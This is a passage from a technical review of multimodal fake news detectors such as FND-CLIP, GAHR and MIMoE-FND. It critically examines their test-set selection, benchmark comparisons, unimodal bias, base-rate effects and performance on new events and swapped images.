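Zhou and colleagues trained FND-CLIP for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and reported results from the epoch with the best test accuracy. They say they did this to avoid overfitting, but it fits the choice of model to the test posts. The usual solution is to choose the epoch on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end.

The inflation is likely to be largest on the smallest test set. Suppose the true accuracy were 0.90 at every epoch, and the 50 test results varied independently around it. On 104 posts, the standard deviation of a result would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 104) = 0.029. The best of the 50 results would on average be about 2.25 standard deviations above the true accuracy, or almost 0.97. On Weibo's 1,996 posts, the best result would be only about 0.915. These figures overstate the inflation because the results are not actually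 independent. The network changes gradually from one epoch to the next, and the test posts stay the same.

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured the effect of a similar practice while developing VERITE. From published code, they inferred that earlier studies of a widely used Twitter dataset had tuned their settings on the test set. They first did the same, to make their results comparable, and then repeated the experiments with a separate validation set. Accuracy fell from 83.7 to 81.0 percent for an image-only detector and from 79.7 to 76.7 percent for one that used text and image. Part of the drop may be due to having less training data, since a tenth of the training posts went to the validation set.

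### Comparisons with other detectors

Zhou and colleagues report that FND-CLIP outperforms the best earlier detector by 0.7 points on Weibo, 6.8 on Politifact and 1.3 on GossipCop. They took the earlier scores from the papers that introduced those detectors, and the test sets evidently differed.

On Weibo, the closest rival is a detector called LIIMR, with an accuracy of 0.900, a recall of 0.823 for fake news and a recall of 0.941 for real news. Accuracy is the average of the two recalls, weighted by the share of each class. If s is the share of fake posts, then

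0.823s + 0.941(1 − s) = 0.900,

which gives s = 0.35. About 35 percent of LIIMR's test posts must therefore have been fake, compared with about half of FND-CLIP's. With equal classes, LIIMR's recalls would give an accuracy of 0.882, so a comparison on the same posts might have favoured FND-CLIP more. The scores for SpotFake, another rival, imply that 77 percent of its test posts were fake. Its accuracy of 0.892 would drop to 0.81 with equal classes.

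Later papers often reuse the published scores, including their mistakes. The main results table for FND-CLIP gives a precision of 0.914 and a recall of 0.901 for real news on Weibo, but the ablation table has them the other way round. The ablation table is almost certainly right. If the recall were 0.901 for both classes, the accuracy would also be 0.901, whereas recalls of 0.901 and 0.914 average to the reported 0.907. *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reprints the main table's row, with the numbers still swapped, next to the results for its own detector, MIMoE-FND.

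*IMEX-FND* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a more recent comparison, but it is probably not a replication. The paper presents its results as averages over ten runs. However, all 14 of its figures for FND-CLIP on Weibo and GossipCop are 0.002 or 0.003 below the published ones, and the swapped numbers are still swapped. Its Weibo figures for EANN, a detector from 2018, are also each 0.002 below the published ones. Independent training runs would not produce such a regular pattern, so this table does not confirm FND-CLIP's accuracy.

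### Rerunning older detectors

Shen and colleagues did rerun eight older detectors, though not FND-CLIP, when they tested GAHR. They removed posts with broken links, unreadable images or missing text, and gave all the detectors the same training, validation and test posts. They used official splits where these existed and otherwise made their own, keeping each event in a single part. They trained every detector five times from different random starting points. Several scores changed considerably:

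| Detector | Dataset | Earlier published accuracy | Accuracy in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVAE | Weibo | 0.824 | 0.897 |
| MIMoE-FND | Weibo | 0.928 | 0.951 |
| MIMoE-FND | Weibo21 | 0.956 | 0.900 |
| MIMoE-FND | GossipCop | 0.895 | 0.825 |

Across the five runs, the standard deviation was 0.007 for MVAE on Weibo and between 0.010 and 0.013 for MIMoE-FND, so random variation in training cannot explain the larger changes. Shen and colleagues changed the cleaning, the splits and possibly the training settings at the same time, without measuring the effect of each. Results reported on GossipCop may also come from different sets of posts, since Zhou and colleagues used 12,840 posts while Shen and colleagues list 22,140 before cleaning.

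The scores rose on Weibo and fell on the other two datasets, so the earlier figures were not consistently too high. The rerun does show that a difference of two or three points between papers is weak evidence of which detector is better. The change in test conditions changed MVAE's score on Weibo by seven points, ten times the margin by which FND-CLIP beat LIIMR.

Even under identical conditions, the top detectors are often too close to separate. On Weibo, GAHR scored 0.955 and MIMoE-FND 0.951, with standard deviations of about 0.01. On GossipCop, their accuracies were 0.829 and 0.825, but they behaved very differently:

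| GossipCop, rerun | Accuracy | Precision, fake | Recall, fake | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMoE-FND | 0.825 | 0.762 | 0.289 | 0.835 |
| GAHR | 0.829 | 0.603 | 0.599 | 0.840 |

GAHR catches twice as many fakes as MIMoE-FND, but more of its flags are wrong. Their AUCs, which do not depend on the cut-off, are almost the same, so most of the difference in recall probably comes from where each detector's scores fall relative to the cut-off. Lowering MIMoE-FND's cut-off might give it much the same trade-off as GAHR.

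### How much the text contributes

Ablations avoid some of these problems because they compare versions of one detector on the same test posts. Zhou and colleagues removed parts of FND-CLIP and trained each version from scratch. The accuracies were:

| Version | Weibo | Politifact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FND-CLIP | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.880 |
| Without modality-wise attention | 0.897 | 0.942 | 0.873 |
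| Without the fused feature | 0.893 | 0.903 | 0.874 |
| Without CLIP (BERT and ResNet only) | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.870 |
| Text only (BERT) | 0.872 | 0.903 | 0.871 |
| Fused CLIP feature only | 0.817 | 0.903 | 0.862 |
| Image only (ResNet) | 0.796 | 0.748 | 0.814 |

BERT alone, without the image, comes close to the full detector's accuracy. The other parts together add 3.5 points on Weibo, 0.9 on GossipCop and 3.9 on Politifact, where the gain amounts to four more posts classified correctly.

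Adding ResNet to BERT barely changes accuracy, which rises by 0.2 points on Weibo and falls by one post on Politifact and 0.1 points on GossipCop. The larger gains appear only when CLIP is added. Some of that improvement may come from a better representation of the text rather than from comparing text and image, because CLIP also adds a second text encoder. Zhou and colleagues did not test BERT with CLIP's text encoder and no image, which would help separate the two effects. Removing the fused feature, the part most closely tied to the combination of text and image, lowers accuracy by 1.4 points on Weibo, four posts on Politifact and 0.6 points on GossipCop.

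The evidence for modality-wise attention is weaker still. On Politifact, the detector without it catches one fewer fake and wrongly flags one fewer real post, so the accuracy is unchanged. On GossipCop, removing it lowers the accuracy by 0.7 points but raises the recall for fake news from 0.549 to 0.567. The paper does not report variation between training runs, so it is unclear whether differences this small would recur in a second run.

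Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a more elaborate design. MIMoE-FND sends each post to one of four fusion networks, depending on whether the text and image match according to CLIP and whether each leads to the same verdict on its own. With text alone, accuracy was 0.888 on Weibo, 0.882 on GossipCop and 0.925 on Weibo21, or 4.0, 1.3 and 3.1 points below the full detector. Combining modalities can also reduce accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained the routing with only one of its two signals, accuracy on Weibo fell to 0.815, below the 0.888 from text alone.

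Shen and colleagues removed each modality from GAHR in turn. Besides Weibo21 and their own Weibo26, they used AMG, an English dataset of 5,022 posts from 2016 to 2024:

| Version | AMG | Weibo21 | Weibo26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GAHR | 0.843 | 0.927 | 0.910 |
| Without the image | 0.809 | 0.880 | 0.888 |
| Without the text | 0.778 | 0.858 | 0.641 |

Removing the text lowers accuracy more than removing the image on all three datasets, and the gap is by far the largest on Weibo26. Without text, accuracy on Weibo26 is 0.641, which is barely better than labeling every post real, since 62.5 percent of them are. The AUC without text is 0.677, so the images do contain a little information. One likely reason they don't contain more is that Weibo26 pairs genuine news photographs with both true and false generated texts, which makes the photograph a poor clue.

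Adding the image to the text improves GAHR by 2.2 to 4.7 points. On Weibo26, it mainly improves recall for fake news, from 0.874 to 0.914. The reported improvement in F1 for fake news, from 0.859 to 0.905, is probably too large. With 37.5 percent of posts fake, the full model's recalls of 0.914 for fake posts and 0.907 for real ones imply a precision of about 0.855 for fake news, rather than the reported 0.895, and an F1 of about 0.88.

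### Unimodal bias

There are two possible reasons why text alone is nearly enough. The falsehood may be in the text, as in a fabricated story with a decorative image. Or the texts in a collection may have patterns that correlate with the label, such as a topic or writing style that is more common among its fake posts. Either way, a high score doesn't show that a detector can combine text and image. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this problem unimodal bias, meaning that patterns in the data let a model succeed from the text alone or the image alone. They found a bias towards the image in one popular benchmark and towards the text in another.

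The first benchmark, the Twitter dataset mentioned above, has 16,440 training posts but only 410 images, so each image appears about 40 times on average, with different texts. A detector that used only CLIP's image vector reached 83.7 percent accuracy. Adding the text lowered accuracy to 80.5 percent with a simple network and 79.7 percent with a network that used attention. The best published detector that used both modalities had reached 83.1 percent. When Papadopoulos and colleagues gave their multimodal detector the same image with three different captions, it classified all three pairs as true. They point out that the dataset was meant for verifying images and contains many manipulated ones, so the text often matters little. Zhou and colleagues left this dataset out of their experiments because its images repeat and more than 70 percent of its posts concern one event.

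The second benchmark, COSMOS, consists of 1,700 image-caption pairs, half from credible news sources and half from the fact-checking site Snopes. A detector that received only the caption had the highest accuracy, 72.6 percent. Adding the image lowered accuracy to 66.9 percent, or to 61.8 percent with attention. Papadopoulos and colleagues inspected 200 of the pairs and classified 48 percent as cases where the falsehood is in one modality, mostly false claims with a loosely related picture.

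The bias on COSMOS also depended on the training data. It appeared when the detectors learned from captions that people wrote to mislead or that a program altered. After training on out-of-context pairs, where every caption is true, the caption-only detectors did no better than guessing. Human-written falsehoods and altered captions seem to have recognisable wording, and a network that learns to rely on it uses the image less.

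### How VERITE balances its pairs

VERITE is designed to make such shortcuts useless. Papadopoulos and colleagues took the photograph, the false caption and the true caption from each of 338 Snopes and Reuters articles about miscaptioned photographs. They rewrote the false captions in the style of the true ones and removed telltale words such as "supposedly" and "allegedly". For most of the true captions, they also searched for a similar photograph of something else. The dataset contains 338 true pairs, 338 miscaptioned images and 324 out-of-context pairs.

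Each genuine photograph thus appears once with its true caption and once with a false one, and nearly every true caption appears once with the right photograph and once with a wrong one. A detector that sees only the caption has to give the same answer each time that caption appears. At best, it could recognise all 338 false captions and call every other caption true, which would be right for 676 of the 1,000 pairs. The limit for a detector that sees only the image is 662. To do better, a detector has to use the relation between caption and image.

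None of the detectors came near these limits. The best one, trained on a mixture of artificial out-of-context and miscaptioned pairs, assigned 52.1 percent of the pairs to the right one of three classes. With the same training data, a caption-only detector scored 43.7 percent and an image-only detector 34.8 percent, while always giving the same answer would score at most 33.8 percent. Using both modalities therefore helps on VERITE, unlike on the Twitter dataset or COSMOS. But the best detector recognised only 33.4 percent of the miscaptioned pairs, compared with 52.2 percent of the out-of-context pairs and 70.7 percent of the true ones.

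Balancing only one modality isn't enough to prevent bias towards the other. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested on just the true and miscaptioned pairs, each image still appeared twice but each caption only once. For one of the training sets, the bias towards text then returned, with the caption-only detector scoring 64.8 percent and the version with image and attention 58.4 percent.

Weibo, Politifact and GossipCop have no such balancing, so 0.907 on Weibo and 0.521 on VERITE measure different abilities. VERITE is also harder because it has three classes and its detectors learned from artificial pairs rather than posts like those in the test. Its cases are not representative, because Papadopoulos and colleagues left out posts in which one modality alone misleads, which a platform would still want to catch.

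### Bias in individual posts

A dataset can contain some posts that need both modalities and others that don't, so Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure each post's bias separately in *Unveiling Modality Bias*. Three graduate students rated how far the image alone, the text alone, or only the two together would let them judge each post. They rated 300 posts from Fakeddit, a large Reddit collection, and 300 from MMFakeBench, which contains AI-generated misinformation. By these ratings, 75 percent of the Fakeddit posts and 74 percent of the MMFakeBench posts were balanced.

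Lin and colleagues also developed three automatic measures and combined them by majority vote. One uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly. The payoff V is zero if a detector gets the post wrong. If it gets the post right, V is the number of modalities it used. The contribution of the text is

φ(text) = ½[V(text) + V(both) − V(image)],

and the formula for the image has text and image exchanged. If the text alone and both together give the right answer, but the image alone does not, the text gets ½(1 + 2 − 0) = 1.5 and the image ½(0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5, so the post has a text bias. If only the combination works, each gets ½(0 + 2 − 0) = 1, and the post counts as balanced.

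The other two measures examine how a model reaches its verdict. One tracks how strongly a vision-language model's answer depends on its attention to image and text tokens. The other blanks out parts of the input, such as the main object in the picture or the key words of the text, and estimates which path from input to verdict has the largest effect.

The majority vote agreed with the human raters on 79.3 percent of the Fakeddit posts and 83.3 percent of the MMFakeBench posts. Labelling every post "balanced" would agree with the raters on about 75 percent of Fakeddit posts and 74 percent of MMFakeBench posts, so the gain is only about four points and ten points. The labels also depend on the detectors that supply the predictions. Replacing one detector reduced agreement to as little as 68.3 percent on Fakeddit and 60.0 percent on MMFakeBench, which is lower than labelling every post "balanced"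 would achieve.

A more basic problem is that the Shapley measure labels a post "balanced" both when it needs text and image together and when either is enough alone. If either is enough, the formula gives each ½(1 + 2 − 1) = 1, the same as for a post that needs both. In one experiment, a fine-tuned language model that saw only the text and a fine-tuned vision-language model that saw only the image each classified all 400 validation posts from MMFakeBench correctly. The Shapley measure then labelled every rated post balanced.

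The human ratings by Lin and colleagues help describe what a reader needs to judge a post, but they do not show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. A person who considers a post balanced sees no way to judge it from one modality, but a trained network may find one. On Fakeddit, a fine-tuned language model reached 95.2 percent accuracy from the text alone, while a vision-language model with text and image reached 94.6 percent. Training a detector on each modality separately is a more direct check for shortcuts.

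### When one post in a hundred is fake

Even if FND-CLIP's scores on Weibo were exactly right, they would not show how often its warnings would be correct on a real platform. About half of the Weibo test posts are fake, and on most platforms the share is presumably much lower. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1 percent are fake. FND-CLIP has a recall of 0.901 for fake news and 0.914 for real news, so it wrongly flags 8.6 percent of real posts. If these rates stay the same, the results are:

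| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake posts | 901 | 99 | 1,000 |
| Real posts | 8,514 | 90,486 | 99,000 |
| Total | 9,415 | 90,585 | 100,000 |

Only 901 of the 9,415 flags are correct, or 9.6 percent, compared with about nine in ten on the test set. The detector is no worse than it was there, but real posts now outnumber fake ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on real posts produces more flags than a high success rate on fakes. Accuracy would still be 91.4 percent, though flagging nothing would give 99 percent.

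In general, if s is the share of fake posts, r the recall for fake news and f the share of real posts that the detector flags, the precision is

sr / (sr + (1 − s)f).

With r = 0.901 and f = 0.086, the precision changes with s as follows:

| Share of posts that are fake | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

The detector's output probabilities need the same correction. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of fake and real posts gives a post a 0.9 probability of being fake, and that such estimates are accurate on its test data. The odds that the post is fake are then 9 to 1. With 99 real posts for every fake one, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 percent. At that ratio, a post that the detector scores at 0.99 is equally likely to be fake or real.

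These error rates are much too high for automatic removal, because the platform would delete more than nine real posts for every fake one. Zhou and colleagues cite the recall of over 0.9 for real news on all three datasets as a sign that FND-CLIP rarely mistakes real news for fake, but on a platform where most posts are real, wrongly flagging even 8.6 percent of them would remove many real posts. For nine in ten removals to be correct at the same recall for fake news, the detector could flag only about 0.1 percent of real posts instead of 8.6 percent. A higher cut-off might achieve that, but the paper gives results for only one cut-off on each dataset, so we can't tell how many fakes FND-CLIP would still catch.

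Human review is a more realistic use. Reviewers would have to check 9,415 posts instead of 100,000 and could find 901 of the 1,000 fakes among them. At three minutes per post, this would take about 470 hours instead of 5,000. They could also start with the highest scores, where the share of fakes should be greater. But most flags would still be false alarms, and reviewers would have to investigate each one from the beginning because FND-CLIP outputs only a verdict. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain which part of a post is suspicious.

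## Testing on new events

A detector is most useful while a story is new, before fact-checkers have checked it. A high test score does not show that it can judge new stories, because the posts in a dataset cluster around events. A network can lower its training loss by learning which names, places and pictures went with fake posts, without learning any general signs of falsehood. *EANN* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes such clues as event-specific features. They help the detector judge further posts about the same event but can mislead it about the next one.

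Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, found similar clues in FakeNewsNet, which includes GossipCop and Politifact. They trained a simple classifier on the words in its headlines. The five words that counted most towards "unreliable" were all names, including "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how fact-checking sites choose stories, since most of the unreliable articles have clickbait headlines about celebrities. A detector that has learned this pattern may label an accurate report about Brad Pitt as unreliable.

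### How a random split rewards memorisation

Suppose a dataset has 400 posts about four events:

| Event | Fake posts | Real posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 90 | 10 |
| Election | 10 | 90 |
| Earthquake | 90 | 10 |
| Football final | 10 | 90 |

Detector A learns only the more common label for each event in its training data. Detector B does not use the event. It relies on general signs such as tone and is right 75 percent of the time on any event.

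A random split puts posts about all four events in both the training set and the test set. Detector A labels every hurricane and earthquake post fake and every other post real, which gives it an accuracy of 0.90, while B scores 0.75. An event split might use the hurricane and the election for training and the other two events for testing. A has no rule for an earthquake or a football final, so it can only guess and scores about 0.50, while B still scores 0.75. Choosing a detector by its score on the random split would therefore mean picking A, which is worse on new events.

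Detector A can also do worse than guessing. If another hurricane arrives and 90 of 100 posts about it are genuine, A still labels them all fake and gets only 10 right.

Repeated pictures have the same effect. Under a random split, the picture in a test post is new to the detector only if every other post with that picture is also in the test set. If three posts share a picture and 80 percent of posts go into training, the chance of this is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If 20 posts share it, the chance is practically zero.

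### The Twitter (MediaEval) data

The Twitter dataset that Zhou and colleagues left out of the FND-CLIP experiments comes from the Verifying Multimedia Use task in the MediaEval benchmark series. The dataset has few images and one event dominates it, so a model can easily overfit.

That is a sensible reason not to train on the MediaEval dataset, but leaving it out also removed a useful test, because its official training and test parts have no events in common. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the same event can appear in both the training and test posts of the three datasets they kept, so it is unclear how much memorised events contribute to FND-CLIP's accuracy of 0.907 on Weibo.

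Tahmasebi, Hakimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization for Multimodal Fake News Detection*, tested five detectors on the 2015 and 2016 editions of the MediaEval data. Three were their own. MLP-CLIP feeds the text and image vectors from CLIP ViT-B/32, the version in FND-CLIP, into a small network. BERT-ResNet is similar but uses BERT and a 50-layer ResNet. CLIP-MMBT combines BERT with a CLIP image encoder in a more elaborate network. They also reran two older detectors, SpotFake and BDANN. The F1 scores were:

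| Detector | 2015 test set | 2016 test set |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-CLIP | 0.933 | 0.806 |
| BERT-ResNet | 0.872 | 0.632 |
| SpotFake | 0.827 | 0.727 |
| BDANN | 0.723 | 0.599 |
| CLIP-MMBT | 0.677 | 0.640 |

These scores are evidently averages over the two classes, so random guessing would score about 0.50. BERT-ResNet is therefore not far above chance on the 2016 events.

Every detector did worse on the 2016 test set. Both test sets contain only new events, so this decline does not measure how much worse the detectors do on new events than on familiar ones. Measuring that would require a random split of the same posts, which the study does not include. The table does show that the result of an event test depends heavily on which events it contains.

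Detectors scored lower in 2016 than in 2015, probably because the 2016 events were harder or less like the earlier ones. A shortage of training data cannot explain the drop. The published counts suggest that the 2016 training set combined the 2015 training and test sets, which gave the detectors more posts from more events (10,603 posts instead of 8,671).

MLP-CLIP had the highest score on both sets, and its lead over BERT-ResNet grew from 0.06 to 0.17. Because the two designs are similar apart from their encoders, the wider lead suggests that CLIP's features transfer better to new events. The weak results of CLIP-MMBT show that a CLIP image encoder alone does not guarantee this. FND-CLIP combines CLIP with BERT and ResNet, so its performance on these events is hard to predict from the table.

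### Random, time-ordered and event splits

A random split measures how well a detector recognises posts like those in its training data. This is a fair test for a platform that wants to catch new copies of known stories. Random splits are still in use. For example, *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (2026) splits the FineFake dataset by individual item, so posts about one event can appear in both the training and test sets.

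A time-ordered split uses older posts for training and newer ones for testing. It comes closest to real use, since a platform can only train on past posts. The test posts cover new events but also old stories that are circulating again.

An event split removes these returning stories, so it measures performance only on unseen events. However, it is less realistic in its timing, because a model may be trained on events from 2021 and tested on events from 2015. It also requires deciding which posts belong to the same event. Shen and colleagues, for instance, grouped the posts in Weibo26 automatically by similarity of meaning. If such a method splits one event into two, posts about that event can still end up in both the training and test sets.

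The best direct comparison of time-ordered and event splits comes from short videos, a related format. For *FakeSV*, Qi, Bu and colleagues (2022) collected 1,827 fake and 1,827 real news videos from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kuaishou, covering 738 events. Their detector, SV-FEND, uses a video's text, sound, pictures and comments, and information about the publisher. It does not use CLIP. It was 81.05 percent accurate on the time-ordered split and 79.31 percent on the event split.

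Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to long-standing fakes. In 39 percent of the 434 events for which they had debunking videos, new fake videos appeared after the debunking. One false story returned each year around the Mid-Autumn Festival. A detector that has learned the earlier versions has an advantage on a time-ordered split and in practice.

However, the 1.7-point gap is smaller than the 2.75-point standard deviation in accuracy across five groups of events in the event test. One of the four older detectors in the study did slightly better on the event split.

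Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T3SVFND*, later ran more detectors on both splits. Their results include a useful control, GPT-4, which had no training on these videos. The accuracies in percent were:

| Detector | Time-ordered split | Event split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.84 | 76.84 |
| SV-FEND | 81.18 | 78.45 |
| T3SVFND | 84.50 | 80.93 |

GPT-4 could not have memorised the training videos, yet it also scored one point lower on the event split than on the time-ordered split, so the time-ordered test videos may be slightly easier. The trained detectors lost 2.7 and 3.6 points, and perhaps two points of that drop occurred because the test set no longer contained stories they had seen in training.

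### Does accuracy decline with time?

A time-ordered test can also show how quickly a detector goes out of date. Han, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection*, sorted GossipCop articles by date, trained on the oldest 70 percent, and measured performance on the rest week by week for half a year. They compared four models, none of which used images. One used the text, one used the relations between people and things named in the text, one used how the story spread on Twitter, and one combined all three.

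In the first few weeks, performance fell more noticeably for the two models based on an article's content than for the spreading model or the combined model. All four were fairly stable from week 5 to week 25. One would expect this if the content models had learned both lasting patterns and some details of current stories that soon stopped being useful. But the size of the early drop is uncertain because the results appear only as curves and the weekly groups of articles are small.

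Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues trained RoBERTa on news articles from 2018 and tested it on each month of 2019. They found no clear relationship between accuracy and the length of time between the training and test articles.

This may be because memorising events helped little in this dataset. Its labels apply to whole news outlets, and reliable and unreliable outlets often cover the same event. For example, within two days, more than 60 outlets published over 100 articles about a trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Recognising the agreement would not help a detector identify which outlets were reliable.

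RoBERTa relied on a different shortcut. On a random split it was 96.9 percent accurate, but when no outlet appeared in both the training and test sets, its average accuracy fell to 80.4 percent. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues also shuffled the labels among outlets at random, so the labels no longer measured reliability. RoBERTa still predicted them with 95.0 percent accuracy on a random split, so it must have recognised the outlets. An outlet's style can stay the same for years, which would explain why a detector that relies on it does not get noticeably worse over twelve months.

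The study therefore does not show that detectors for social media posts stay accurate. It also covers only a short period, and Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues caution that a longer gap or a major event such as COVID-19 might change the result. They still recommend separating training and test data by date.

### Event-adversarial training

EANN (Event Adversarial Neural Network) is an early attempt to keep a model from memorising events during training. Its feature extractor turns the text and image into a joint feature. A detector uses this feature to estimate whether the post is fake, and a second small network, the event discriminator, uses it to predict which training event the post is about.

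The discriminator learns to recognise events as well as it can. The feature extractor learns to help the detector and hinder the discriminator. Its loss is

L = L_d − λL_e,

where L_d is the detector's cross-entropy, L_e is the discriminator's, and λ controls how strongly the training suppresses information about events. Wang and colleagues set λ to 1. Because of the minus sign, the feature extractor benefits when the discriminator makes mistakes.

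Suppose there are four training events of equal size and λ = 1. With a feature that contains the event's name, the detector loss is 0.30 and the discriminator assigns the right event a probability of 0.90. The event loss is then −log 0.90 = 0.11, and L = 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19. With a feature that contains only wording common to fake posts about all four events, the detector loss rises to 0.50, but the discriminator can only give each event a probability of 0.25. The event loss is then 1.39, and L = 0.50 − 1.39 = −0.89. Minimizing L therefore selects the second feature, although it is worse for classifying the training posts. With λ = 0.1, L would be 0.29 for the first feature and 0.36 for the second, so training would select the event's name.

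A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator lets the program make both adjustments in one pass. The layer passes the feature to the discriminator unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient by −λ before passing it to the extractor, so the extractor's update makes the event harder to recognise instead of easier. A new post needs no event label because the discriminator isn't used to classify posts as real or fake.

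Wang and colleagues tested EANN with and without the discriminator on Twitter and Weibo, splitting both datasets by event. The discriminator raised accuracy from 0.648 to 0.715 on Twitter and from 0.795 to 0.827 on Weibo. The larger gain on Twitter fits their explanation that its texts are full of event-specific clues. A text-only model had an accuracy of only 0.532 on Twitter, compared with 0.763 on Weibo.

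Later comparisons sometimes misreport these scores. Tahmasebi and colleagues list an F1 of 0.829 for EANN on the 2015 MediaEval data, but this is its published score on Weibo. Its F1 on Twitter was 0.719.

Event-adversarial training has a problem when labels are correlated with events. Suppose two of the four events have only fake posts and the other two only real ones. A feature that reveals only the correct label has a detector loss of 0, but it narrows the possible events from four to two. The event loss is then ln 2 = 0.69, and subtracting it with λ = 1 gives a total of −0.69. A feature with no information has a detector loss of 0.69 and an event loss of ln 4 = 1.39, which also gives −0.69. Because the totals are equal, training would not favor the perfect feature over the empty one. Real datasets are less extreme, but the method is likely to discard useful evidence when most events are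 mainly fake or mainly real.

### Domain-aware models and broader training data

Domain adaptation methods such as EANN are meant to make a model trained on one domain, such as an event, subject area or platform, work on another. *MetaDetector* uses a weighted form of adversarial training to transfer knowledge from past events to a new one. It is also designed to limit negative transfer, in which knowledge from very different events makes a detector worse. In tests on Weibo and Twitter data, it outperformed earlier methods, particularly when the events differed greatly.

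Independent tests of domain-aware detectors are less encouraging. BDANN adds a domain classifier to a detector based on BERT, and its published F1 on the 2016 MediaEval data was 0.795. When Tahmasebi and colleagues ran its official code on their version of the data, the F1 was 0.599, below the 0.727 of SpotFake, a simpler detector without a domain classifier. They suggest that the posts they selected were harder.

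DAMMFND, a domain-aware detector from 2025, also had mixed results when Shen and colleagues reran it. On Weibo21, its accuracy was 0.902, second only to that of their own detector, GAHR. On PHEME, a collection of English tweets about a small number of news events, its accuracy with an event split was 0.788, lower than the 0.840 achieved by HMCAN, a detector from 2021.

Training on a wider range of topics may help only if the added examples resemble the posts that the detector has to judge. Tahmasebi and colleagues added 258,488 genuine news photographs with their captions to MLP-CLIP's training data, along with altered copies labelled as fake. The detector became better at recognising posts with swapped images or events, but its accuracy on the original 2015 test set fell from 0.93 to between 0.68 and 0.70. Labelling every post real would give 0.63. One likely reason for the drop is that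 professional captions and automatically altered copies have little in common with real and fake tweets.

### Test-time training

Test-time training adapts a detector to new posts before it classifies them. The adaptation uses a task that needs no labels, so no one has to know beforehand which posts are fake.

In T3SVFND, the task is to fill in missing words. During normal training, the program hides 15 percent of the words in a video's text, and the network learns to predict them from the remaining words, the sound and selected frames, while also learning to classify videos. When videos about new events arrive, the network trains on the missing-word task with these videos before classifying them, while the final classifier stays fixed. This extra training can help the network learn the new events' vocabulary and how their texts relate to sound and pictures, but not which claims are true.

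On the event split of FakeSV, adapting to the new videos raised accuracy from 77.58 to 80.93 percent. Word prediction during normal training had almost no effect on its own, since a version without it scored 77.53 percent.

The result may be somewhat optimistic. The published procedure alternates between training on labelled videos and adapting to the test videos, so the program has access to the test videos, without their labels, throughout. A platform would have to collect a batch of posts about a new event before it could adapt the program, and the first posts would not benefit. Zhang and colleagues also compared settings for the share of hidden words and the weight of the word task by measuring accuracy on one of the five groups of test events. If they used these comparisons to choose the final settings, the test was not fully independent.

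FND-CLIP could not use this method unchanged, because its BERT and CLIP encoders are frozen and it has no training task that works without labels. Matching images with their own texts could be such a task, but it would train the network to treat misleading pairs as correct matches.

### Recent tests of CLIP-based detectors

Event tests of CLIP-based image-text detectors from 2025 and 2026 seem to be few. The main example is the comparison by Shen and colleagues, which includes event splits of PHEME and Weibo26. GAHR and MIMoE-FND both use CLIP. The accuracies were:

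| Detector | PHEME | Weibo26 |
|---|---|---|
| GAHR | 0.860 | 0.910 |
| MIMoE-FND | 0.845 | 0.895 |
| DAMMFND | 0.788 | 0.883 |
| MVAE | 0.774 | 0.810 |

The recalls published for PHEME imply that about 29 percent of its test posts are fake, so labelling every post real would give an accuracy of about 0.71. GAHR clearly does better and detects 82 percent of the fakes. It beats HMCAN by only two points, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.014, so the newer design adds little on these events.

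These results show that a CLIP-based detector can still be useful on new events. But PHEME dates from 2014 and 2015 and covers few events, so a different selection of events could give a rather different score, just as scores differed between the two MediaEval sets. In Weibo26, most posts contain text or images that Shen and colleagues generated. This may leave similar traces in posts about different events, which a detector can learn.

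Tests across datasets are stricter, because the source and style of the posts change as well as the events. For example, MUSE and AITR are less accurate on VERITE than on NewsCLIPpings, but this drop can't be attributed to new events alone, because the kind of case and the quality of the evidence also changed.

Shen and colleagues did not test GAHR on a random split of PHEME or Weibo26, so how much accuracy it loses on new events is unknown. A straightforward way to measure the loss would be to train the same detector on a random split and an event split of the same posts, with equal numbers of training examples, and repeat the comparison with different groups of test events.

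## Testing on swapped, edited and generated images

An event split tests a detector on new stories but leaves the posts unchanged. Researchers also test detectors by changing the images in posts. Some replace the image with a genuine photograph from another event, some use edited or generated images, and some alter the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A photograph from another event usually makes a real post misleading, and an edited or generated image may do so, so the correct verdict can change. An invisible change to the pixels should not affect the verdict.

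### Swapping the image or the event

Tahmasebi and colleagues took 100 real posts from the 2015 MediaEval data and made four altered versions of each. In two versions, they replaced the image, either with a random one from a different event or with a similar one from the same event, which they checked by hand. In the other two, they replaced the event's name in the text with that of another event, or deleted it. Using an image or name from another event makes a post false. The post stays true with a similar image from the same event, and usually also when the name is deleted (an expert judged that deletion made only 6 of the 100 posts fake).

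The table shows how many of the 100 posts each detector called fake:

| Detector | Unaltered | Image from same event | Image from another event | Name of another event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| MLP-CLIP | 27 | 31 | 40 | 51 |
| BERT-ResNet | 28 | 21 | 25 | 28 |
| SpotFake | 37 | 18 | 30 | 37 |
| BDANN | 16 | 15 | 12 | 19 |
| CLIP-MMBT | 3 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

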